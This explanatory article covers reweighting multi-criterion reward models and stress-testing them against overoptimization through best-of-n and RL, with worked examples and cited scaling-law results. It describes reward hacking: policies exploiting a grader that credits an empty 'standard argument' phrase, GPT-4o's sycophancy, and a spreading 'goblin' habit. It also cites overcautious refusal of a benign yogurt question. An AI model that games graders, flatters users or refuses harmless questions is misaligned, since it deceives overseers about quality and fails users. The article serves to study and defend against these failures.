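# Stress-testing a reweighted reward model by optimizing against it

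## What a reweighted reward model is and why held-out agreement is not enough

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for better answers. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several answers from a language model, or to train a language model to write answers that score well. In both cases, the language model is called the policy. Many reward models score an answer on several criteria, such as the validity of a derivation or the clarity of the layout, and return a weighted sum of those scores. When a policy drifts towards long, neatly formatted and confident answers with poor reasoning, an obvious fix is to reweight the reward model, which means changing how much each criterion counts without changing the criteria themselves.

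Reward weights matter a good deal, and developers can shift them without meaning to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the chat model GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good before the release.

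### From preference pairs to a weighted sum

The usual way to train a reward model appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The researchers then trained a model to output one number r per answer, so that the difference between two numbers fixes the probability that a labeler would choose one answer over the other:

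P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. A gap of 1 in favour of A means labelers are expected to choose A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability that the formula assigns to the labelers' actual choices.

A reward model of this kind has no visible weights. If labelers tended to choose longer answers, length counts for something in r, and nobody can read off how much. Developers who want control over the mixture score each criterion separately and combine the scores:

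R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … = Σ wₖsₖ

Here sₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. The aggregation is the rule that combines the criterion scores into one reward, most commonly a weighted sum.

A rubric, a list of weighted criteria usually written for one prompt, leads to the same sum. A second language model, the grader, reads the answer and returns 1 or 0 for each criterion. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows negative weights for undesirable properties. An answer that avoids such a property earns the size of its weight, and the total is divided by the sum of all the weights' sizes. Suppose a rubric assigns +5 to a valid derivation, +2 to clear layout and −3 to unjustified claims of certainty.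 An answer with a valid derivation, unclear layout and no unjustified claims of certainty earns (5 + 0 + 3)/10 = 0.8, while one with an invalid derivation, clear layout and unjustified claims of certainty earns (0 + 2 + 0)/10 = 0.2.

A criterion's weight can still misrepresent its effect on the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes this explicit arithmetic from implicit aggregation, in which a grader receives all the criteria with their weights and returns a single score. Changing a weight then changes the wording of a prompt, which has no fixed effect on the reward. Even with explicit arithmetic, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) argues, equally weighted criteria can contribute unequal gains when the grader gives continuous scores. For example, if a good derivation raises the grader's score from 0.4 to 0.6 and good formatting raises it from 0.1 to 0.9, then at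 weights of 0.7 and 0.3 the derivation adds 0.14 to the reward and the formatting adds 0.24. Rounding every score to yes or no removes the imbalance but creates many ties.

### One mathematics problem under two weightings

The number 360 has 4 · 3 · 2 = 24 positive divisors, because 360 = 2³ · 3² · 5 and each divisor contains one of four powers of 2, one of three powers of 3 and one of two powers of 5. Answer A gives this argument in one line. Answer B fills a page with headings, numbered steps and a boxed result. It factorizes 360 correctly but multiplies the exponents themselves, 3 · 2 · 1, and gets 6. Answer C is just as long and tidy. It names the correct theorem and applies it correctly, but it factorizes 360 as 2² · 3² · 5, which is 180, and so gets 18. The scores below are invented for illustration and assume a grader that looks for the right theorem but doesn't multiply the factors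 back together.

| Answer | Derivation | Detail | Formatting | Reward at weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Reward at weights 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.775 |
| B: long, plainly wrong | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.495 |
| C: long, wrong where the grader does not check | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Under the first weights, B beats A by 0.14. Moving weight from presentation to the derivation puts A ahead by 0.28, as the designers wanted. If detail and formatting carry equal weights, A wins whenever the derivation has more than half the total weight.

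Answer C scores highest under both weightings, and the new weights also increase the reward for its kind of error. Moving from B, whose mistake the grader catches, to C, whose mistake it misses, used to add 0.26 to the score and now adds 0.455. The extra weight on reasoning applies to whatever the grader accepts as reasoning. Whether the reweighting still works once a policy is optimized against it therefore depends on how often that policy produces answers like C.

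### What held-out agreement leaves out

Developers usually first check a reward model's held-out agreement, also called accuracy, which is the share of unseen answer pairs that it ranks as the reference labels do. The old weights rank one such pair, A and B, wrongly and the new weights rank it correctly, so agreement would rise on a test set full of similar pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 71.0%, 75.6% and 81.2% agreement with human judgments on a held-out set for three reward models of increasing size. Most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder variant in which the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing yields 25% instead of 50%.

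These figures are all averages over a fixed set of answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to compute exactly. A policy can produce five answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005 and true values 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, respectively. A flawed score ranks the two rarest answers highest and puts the rarest first, even though it is the worse of the two.

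The flawed score correctly orders about 94% of pairs of different answers drawn from this policy (the percentage follows from Wahi's numbers), because the pairs it gets wrong rarely come up. But when we draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score, the average true value rises from 0.31 to 0.68 at eight draws, then falls towards 0.10 as n grows and the one-in-200 answer turns up in nearly every batch. A second flawed score in the same example overrates the most common answer. It orders only about 21% of pairs correctly, so any held-out test would expose it. Held-out agreement weights an error by how common it is before optimization starts, which is a poor guide to how common it will be afterwards.

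Testing on new questions does not solve this problem. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization. In overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. In overoptimization, the policy earns more reward, even on new prompts, but the reward diverges from what users want. A held-out set can reveal overfitting, but to reveal overoptimization, it would need to contain the kinds of answers that training moves the policy toward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that reward models tend to be inaccurate on precisely those answers. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF.

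### Two ways of applying pressure

Wahi's example uses best-of-n, which means sampling n answers to a prompt, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest reward. The policy stays the same. KL divergence, in nats (the unit based on natural logarithms), is the usual measure of how far the kept answers have moved from the starting policy's. Under best-of-n, it grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

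In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy makes the high-scoring answers more probable before the next round. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each answer's reward with the reward predicted by a second network, the value function, and limits how much a single update can change the probabilities. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a penalty on the KL divergence also kept the policy near its starting point.

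*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value function. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that paper), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that because GRPO relies on this comparison within the group, developers often run it with far more samples per prompt than PPO.

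If all 64 answers fail the derivation criterion, or all of them pass, the subtraction cancels that criterion out, whatever its weight. Detail and formatting then determine which answers training reinforces, even at weights of 0.15, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences that remain. Reweighting towards reasoning may therefore have no effect on very hard or very easy problems.

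Best-of-n can only return what the starting policy already writes, and an answer with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear among 16 samples. Reinforcement learning also builds on what the policy can already write, since a language model normally gives every possible text some tiny probability, as Wahi observes. But its gains accumulate over rounds. If a rare answer appears once and gets a high reward, it becomes a little more likely to appear in the next round and be rewarded again. In *DeepSeekMath*, training improved the accuracy of a majority vote among K answers but barely changed the share of problems with at least one correct answer among K, which fits this picture of probability shifting among answers the model could already produce.

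OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit through several model generations. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers written without the Nerdy instruction, and model-written examples carried it into later training data. An empty phrase that a grader accepts as proof could spread the same way and do more harm.

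Training also tends to improve the easiest criteria first, and how easy a criterion is to satisfy depends on the policy, not on the criterion's weight. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on instruction-following prompts with an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria each. The criteria for style, phrasing and format improved most, while some factual criteria stayed unmet. This was a single run of 50 steps, and a check with a different grader was inconclusive, so it is weak evidence alone. It does agree with Lambert's intuition that reinforcement learning improves whichever objective is easiest.

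### Gold judgments and their weaknesses

The proxy reward is the score that selection or training maximizes. To check whether it still tracks quality, developers need a gold judgment, a more trusted assessment that plays no part in the optimization. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while gold judgments fall. Every gold judgment has some error, and the choice of judgment matters a lot when testing a reweighting, because one with the same bias toward length or confidence as the old weights will make a real improvement look like a loss.

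People are the natural standard, but they disagree. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% among annotators and researchers. They also cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, and they warn that people can approve wrong answers because they sound confident. If the reward model learned from human approval, human evaluators can make the same mistakes it does.

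In mathematics, graders can avoid judgments of taste by checking responses against a known final answer. This check would mark A right and B and C wrong, with almost no effort. But it works only for problems with a definite result, and it passes a nonsensical derivation that happens to end in 24. Extracting the final answer from a text with a program is also unreliable, so Malik and colleagues verified every item in their mathematics set by hand.

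A stronger language model used as a judge can also read the derivation, and a panel of several judges makes any one judge's quirks harder to exploit. But Wahi notes that a whole panel can prefer verbosity or familiar phrasing, and that repeated optimization against the same panel can expose the blind spots its members share.

The remaining option is a second reward model, often a larger one, which takes little enough compute to score every stage of training. Lambert cautions that this "gold" reward model is also a proxy, but it can still be useful. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained with a heavy emphasis on harmlessness refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave such refusals high scores, while a held-out reward model penalized them. The comparison would not have revealed this fault if both reward models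 had learned it from their data.

A full training run with careful gold judgments at the end is the most direct way to test whether a reweighting holds up under optimization, but few developers can run one for every set of weights they want to try. They need to know which test, run before or during training, predicts the result.

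## Testing two weightings by best-of-n selection: a worked example

Best-of-n is the least compute-intensive way to optimize against a reweighted reward model, because the policy stays the same and one batch of answers can be reused for every set of weights. The aim is to find out whether the new weights select better answers than the old ones, and whether they still do as n grows.

### Running the test

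A developer samples N answers to each prompt, has the grader score every answer on every criterion, and stores the separate scores as well as the total. A test with 500 prompts, 256 answers to each and three criteria takes 384,000 grader verdicts. Since the reward is a weighted sum, the developer can then compare any number of weightings by recomputing the totals, without calling the grader again. The developer does have to repeat the grading after rewording a criterion, or after changing the weights if the grader gets them in its prompt and returns a single overall score.

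For each prompt, the developer then picks the answer with the highest total under the old weights and the one with the highest total under the new weights. Only these answers get gold judgments. In the example above, that means at most 1,000 judgments instead of 128,000, which makes it practical to use human judges or a slow check of each derivation. If both weightings pick the same answer to a prompt, that prompt adds nothing to the difference between them and needs no judgment.

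### One pool of answers for every n

A comparison at a single n can mislead, so it's worth tracing how gold scores change from small n to large. Sampling a new batch for each n would waste most of the answers. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a question-answering model that searches the web, gives a more efficient method in an appendix. Sort the N answers to a prompt from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, and let gᵢ be the gold score of the i-th. The estimated gold score of best-of-n is then

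V(n) = Σ gᵢ · C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), summed from i = n to N,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each weight is the chance that answer i wins when we draw n of the N answers at random. For that to happen, the draw must include answer i, and the other n−1 answers must all come from the i−1 below it. With four answers and n = 2, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The estimator averages over every possible subset, so it is unbiased and much less noisy than the result of one random draw.

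At large n, nearly all the weight in the formula falls on a few answers, so gold scores for those few are nearly enough. With N = 256 and n = 64, the top answer carries a quarter of the weight and the top sixteen carry more than 99%. At n = 4 the weight spreads over far more answers, and it may take fewer gold scores to draw a few random batches of four and judge only the winners. At n = N the estimate uses only one answer per prompt, so N should be several times the largest n of interest.

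A rubric of yes-or-no criteria gives many answers the same total. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of estimator and averages the gold scores within each group of tied answers. Without this averaging, the order in which the answers were stored would affect the result.

A short formula gives the KL divergence at each n:

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n selection and the original policy is ln n − (n−1)/n, which is 3.17 nats at n = 64 and 5.93 nats at n = 1,024. To derive this, suppose each answer the policy might write has a rank u between 0 and 1, according to its proxy reward. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the log of that density, ln n + (n−1)·ln u, over best-of-n answers. The average of ln u over those answers is −1/n,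 which gives the formula. The formula doesn't depend on the weights, so two weightings tested at the same n are also at the same KL divergence.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. In their simplest example, a policy has two equally likely answers. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice in a batch, which is a reasonable assumption for long derivations but not for one-word answers. The proof also assumes that no two answers have the same reward. If a coarse rubric produces many ties and they are broken at random, the true divergence is smaller than the formula's value.

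### Two criteria with normally distributed scores

This invented example is simple enough to solve exactly. Every answer has a true quality q. The grader measures it with an error e, so the reasoning grade is A = q + e. The other criterion, B, is a style score unrelated to quality. The variables q, e and B are independent and standard normal. The reward is R = w₁A + w₂B, where the weights (w₁, w₂) change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1).

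Quality enters the reward only through A, so the covariance between R and q is w₁. The variance of R is 2w₁² + w₂², because A has variance 2. Their correlation is therefore

ρ = w₁ / √(2w₁² + w₂²)

which comes to 0.577 under the old weights and 0.705 under the new.

Held-out agreement can be calculated from ρ. For two random answers, the difference in quality and the difference in reward are again normal variables with correlation ρ. The two differences have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 69.6% for the old weights and 74.9% for the new.

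The gain from best-of-n also depends on ρ. If an answer's reward is z standard deviations above average, its expected quality is ρz standard deviations above average. The highest-reward answer of n is on average mₙ standard deviations above the mean reward, where mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws and grows very slowly with n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the classical bound mₙ ≤ √(2 ln n), which is 2.88 at n = 64, while the actual value is about 2.34. The expected gain in quality is ρ·mₙ, which at n = 64 is 1.35 standard deviations under the old weights and 1.65 under the new.

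Agreement and gain both rise with ρ, and the weights affect them only through ρ, so a developer who knew the agreement could calculate the gain at every n without running the best-of-n test. Quality also never falls as n grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same result for a proxy that equals true quality plus independent normal noise. They conclude that the falling gold scores in their experiment must come from another kind of error.

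The new weights also achieve almost all the improvement that reweighting can offer here. Putting all the weight on the reasoning grade would give a correlation of 0.707, agreement of 75% and a gain of 1.66 at n = 64. The remaining error comes from the grader itself, and no choice of weights can remove it.

### A phrase that the grader mistakes for reasoning

Now suppose that 1% of answers, good and bad alike, contain a phrase such as "this follows by a standard argument". The grader counts the phrase as a completed step and adds 4 points to A, although it doesn't make the answer better.

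The phrase adds 4w₁ points to the reward. Dividing by the reward's standard deviation gives 4w₁/√(2w₁² + w₂²), which equals 4ρ. The phrase is therefore worth 2.3 standard deviations under the old weights and 2.8 under the new. In this example, any weights that bring the reward closer to quality also raise the value of the phrase in the same proportion. As with answer C in the divisor problem, putting more weight on reasoning also puts more weight on the grader's mistakes.

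A held-out test would hardly register the problem. About 2% of random pairs include an answer with the phrase, and overall agreement slips from 69.6% to 69.3% under the old weights and from 74.9% to 74.5% under the new. The new weights keep their lead of about five points. But the phrase appears at least once in 47% of pools of 64 answers and in 92% of pools of 256. Numerical integration gives the average quality of the selected answers:

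| n | KL (nats) | Old weights, no phrase | New weights, no phrase | Old weights, with phrase | New weights, with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.63 | 1.99 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 1.88 | 2.29 | 1.19 | 1.20 |

At n = 64, the new weights still select better answers on average than the old weights, but their lead has shrunk from 0.30 to about 0.11. By n = 256, they select worse answers. The average quality of their selected answers falls from 1.24 at n = 64 to 1.12 at n = 256 while the proxy reward keeps rising, which is overoptimization. The old weights show no such drop. The phrase appears in 70% of the answers that the new weights select at n = 256, against 53% for the old weights. A developer who stopped at n = 16 or relied on held-out agreement would have approved the new weights.

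The two weightings are level again at n = 1,024. By then, 94% of the new weights' selections contain the phrase, so it no longer separates the leading answers. Selection again favors quality, but mostly among the ten or so answers in the pool that contain the phrase. The new weights partly recover because good and bad answers use the phrase equally often. The drop would be deeper if mainly poor answers used it.

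The invented numbers determine where the lines cross. With a smaller bonus, the new weights would stay ahead, and with a rarer phrase, the damage would appear at a larger n. Neither change would affect held-out agreement much.

### Why the top of the ranking matters most

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) explain in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that, on problems with right and wrong answers, best-of-2 beats a single sample if and only if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. As n grows, the outcome depends on whether the highest-scoring correct answers outscore the highest-scoring wrong ones, rather than on this pairwise agreement.

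If both sets of scores are normal, and correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the larger spread, best-of-n first helps and later hurts. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Yano and colleagues offer this as a rough scale and not as the exact peak of the curve. Even so, it is very sensitive to the spread. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2, then n* is about 268,000, far beyond what most developers would sample. If it is 1.3, then n* is about 260. The pairwise agreement between correct and wrong answers is 74% in one case and 73% in the other.

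Putting more weight on reasoning should widen the gap between the means. But if the grader's verdicts on wrong answers are erratic, the extra weight also widens the spread of their scores, which lowers n*.

Gui and colleagues reach a related result without assuming normal scores. They plot the average true quality of answers against their rank by proxy reward, and prove that the best-of-n curve can turn down only if this plot turns down somewhere. In the example with the phrase, the plot turns down near the top, where the answers containing the phrase collect. They also show that best-of-n can still lower quality when errors are normal, if the errors are larger for worse answers. In one of their simulations, quality fell as n grew even though the proxy ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

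Other theoretical work examines how much quality best-of-n can lose to an imperfect proxy, and the answer depends on how we measure the proxy's error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the average squared error over answers from the starting policy, which we can estimate from a held-out set. The paper proves that best-of-n can do as well as any method if n is well chosen and the starting policy assigns enough probability to every answer that a good policy would give. Beyond some threshold, though, increasing n can reduce quality. The paper also shows this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy under one reward model rises and then declines as n increases.

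Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, use the largest error instead of the average. They first convert the proxy reward and the true reward to ranks between 0 and 1. Their bound on regret, the shortfall from the best possible answer, is

regret ≤ E·(√C₁ + √C₂) + 2·√( ½ ln(1 + (C₁ − 1)/n) )

E is the largest gap between proxy and true reward on any answer. C₁ is one divided by the probability that the starting policy produces an answer the proxy ranks first, and C₂ is the same quantity for answers with the highest true reward. The last term accounts for the risk of not sampling a top-ranked answer and shrinks towards zero as n, the number of answers drawn, grows. The first term does not depend on n.

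One badly misjudged type of answer is enough to make the first term large, but the bound is of little practical use to developers. Regret can't exceed 1 on this scale, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. If the policy writes its best answers one time in a million, both square roots are 1,000, and the bound falls below 1 only when the largest error is below 0.0005, which is far smaller than any learned grader achieves.

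The experiment by Aminian and colleagues is easier to apply. They gave a small language model, Olmo-2 1B, prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and selected among its answers using either a strong or a weak reward model. A separate language model judged the results. With the weak reward model, harmlessness fell at large n. Selecting answers at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, reduced the drop. This softer selection is useful in deployment, but in a stress test it would hide the failures the developer is looking for.

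Gui and colleagues tested 13 real reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. They found such failures in six of the 65 combinations of model and task, where the top eighth of answers by score was worse than the average answer. All six were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. For three of the reward models involved, including one with 340 billion parameters, any amount of selection by score gave worse results than picking an answer at random.

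Held-out agreement did better in Gui and colleagues' tests than the example with the phrase would suggest. They measured how well different statistics identify the cases in which a limit on n would help. A measure of quality among the top-scoring answers ranked such a case above an ordinary one 98% of the time, and low pairwise accuracy did so 97% of the time. Only nine of the 130 cases were of this kind, and eight of those came from the programming problems, so this comparison is weak evidence. The pools were also small, and a flaw found in 1% of answers would be absent from 72% of pools of 32. Agreement seems good at catching reward models that are broadly bad at a task, but these results provide little evidence about whether it catches rare flaws in otherwise good ones.

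### Keeping the comparison fair

Stored scores make it easy to try many weightings, but the estimate for the top-scoring one will tend to be too high. Suppose twenty weightings are equally good, and each quality estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected maximum of twenty standard normal draws is 1.87, so the top-scoring weighting will appear about 0.09 better than it is, on average. Weightings tested on the same pool share some of their errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The developer should therefore choose the weights on one set of prompts and report the result on fresh ones. Wahi likewise advises keeping an untouched final set for use once an evaluation set has guided development.

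The comparison should also be paired, with both weightings selecting from the same pool of responses for each prompt. Suppose they choose differently on 60 of 500 mathematics problems, and the new weights select a correct answer on 38 of those and the old weights on the other 22. The new weights then lead by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Testing each weighting on its own 500 problems, with accuracy near 60%, would give a standard error of about 3.1 points, and the same lead could easily be luck.

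Everything except the weights has to stay fixed, including the format in which the grader receives the text. Gui and colleagues found one clear failure in mathematics, when they gave a reward model the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. When they kept the usual chat format and only masked the question, they found no clear drop, so the change of format may have caused at least part of the failure.

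A curve that is still rising when n reaches the pool size may fall at larger n. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to a fraction δ of top-scoring answers has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. A phrase found in one answer in 10,000 would appear in only 2.5% of pools of 256, too few to move the average much, but 500 such pools would contain it about thirteen times. If the phrase earned a large enough bonus, those answers would be among the highest-scoring in the whole collection, so it is worth reading the few dozen top-scoring answers under each weighting before trusting the curve.

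The two weightings should be compared at the same n, or at the same KL divergence if ties or repeated answers make the formula inaccurate. This comparison is valid only within one method of optimization. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for a similar improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. A reweighting that holds up at 6 nats of best-of-n could still fail in a training run, before or after the policy has moved 6 nats.

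## The gold reward model experiment of 2022: how quality rises and then falls

Tracing a curve like those in the previous section requires gold scores at every level of optimization, which for a trained policy means scoring new outputs at every checkpoint. To avoid the cost of asking people, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model's scores as the gold scores. They trained smaller reward models on preference labels from the large one, then measured how the gold score changed as they optimized policies against the smaller models.

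### A reward model as the judge

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT work. The researchers sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and always labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way, trained the proxies on 90,000 of them and kept the rest for validation. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In most experiments, the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers written by people.

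The researchers optimized against each proxy with best-of-n, up to n = 60,000, and with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Afterwards, they shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

Under both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Results for single prompts were much noisier. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which had a far higher proxy reward but a gold score of −0.34.

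### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score R against d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted one formula to each method:

R_bon(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The logarithm is natural, and each method has its own α and β. Roughly, α describes how much quality the policy gains early, and β describes how quickly further optimization reduces that gain.

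In the previous section's two-criterion example without the misleading phrase, the quality of the selected answers rises by a nearly constant amount for each unit of d. That amount is α, about 0.76 standard deviations under the old weights and 0.93 under the new, and β is zero because the only errors are independent noise. Gao and colleagues similarly think noise makes α lower than the slope of the proxy reward, and they expect β to come mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy might learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

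The peak is where the slope of the curve reaches zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β).

The whole gain is gone at twice this d, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of βd*.

Here the gain is gone at e times d*, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

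The researchers found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the gold scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training. Its α is the gold score at d = 1, not the initial slope. Alternatives with a finite initial slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

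### An old and a new weighting

Suppose a developer measures best-of-n curves for two sets of weights and finds α = 0.5 and β = 0.10 for the old weights, and α = 0.7 and β = 0.22 for the new. These invented values show how the ranking can depend on where along the curves the developer compares the two sets.

| n | KL (nats) | Gold score, old weights | Gold score, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
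| 16 | 1.84 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

The new weights have the steeper initial slope and give a higher gold score until n is about 43. Their curve peaks at d = 0.7/0.44 = 1.59, or 2.5 nats of KL divergence, with a gold score of 0.56. The curve for the old weights peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gold score of 0.625. A developer who only picks the best of 16 answers should switch to the new weights. One who plans to optimize much harder should keep the old weights or find out what is causing the larger β.

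Reinforcement learning can produce the same reversal. With α = 1.0 and β = 0.4 for the old weights, and α = 1.1 and β = 0.5 for the new, the new weights score higher until 7.4 nats. They peak at 1.66 after 11 nats, while the old weights peak at 1.79 after 20 nats. The location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small errors in the fit can move it a long way. If the true ratio for the old weights were 2.75 instead of 2.5, their peak would be at 33 nats. It is therefore risky to trust a peak predicted by fitting the formula to only the first part of a run.

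### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies could be optimized further before quality fell. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size, with β falling as size increased. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes and only β changed, so proxies of very different quality gave similar gains early in training and differed mainly in how long those gains lasted.

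More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though α and β followed no clear trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but four passes over the same 2,000 did not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, re-examined the effect of data using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They found that the peak gold score grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. This growth is very slow, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For their smallest proxy, log M fits about as well as its square root, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the finding that it is slow. Their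 theory also suggests that the KL divergence a proxy can support grows only with log M.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, and found weak evidence for this. Their finding gives some support to held-out tests, but only among proxies trained in the same way on labels from the same gold model.

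They also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If this held generally, developers could save compute by testing new weights on a small policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give a reason for caution in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where they trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the gold rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around training step 320, while an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130. They measured this in steps, not KL divergence, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, but a test on the smaller policy that stopped at step 300 would have missed the decline in the larger one.

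### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty. At equal KL divergence, runs with a penalty had higher proxy rewards but no better gold scores, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. The penalty made the policy stop changing sooner, which had much the same effect as ending the run early. The researchers warn that these findings may depend on their PPO settings.

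Results from later experiments seem to conflict on whether a weaker penalty is harmful. Raychev and colleagues used online DPO, which trains the policy on pairs of its own answers ranked by a judge. When they weakened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on an Elo scale, the kind used in chess. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with RLOO, a relative of GRPO. Under their usual penalty, the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. In an exploratory run with a penalty one-fifth as strong, the score fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties.

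The two results are compatible if the penalty mainly determines how far along the curve a run gets. Weakening it helps a policy that would otherwise stop before the peak and harms one that would go past it. A strong penalty can therefore make a flawed reweighting look safe by stopping the run before quality falls. A stress test should include at least one run with a weak penalty or none, even if the developer plans to use a stronger one in final training.

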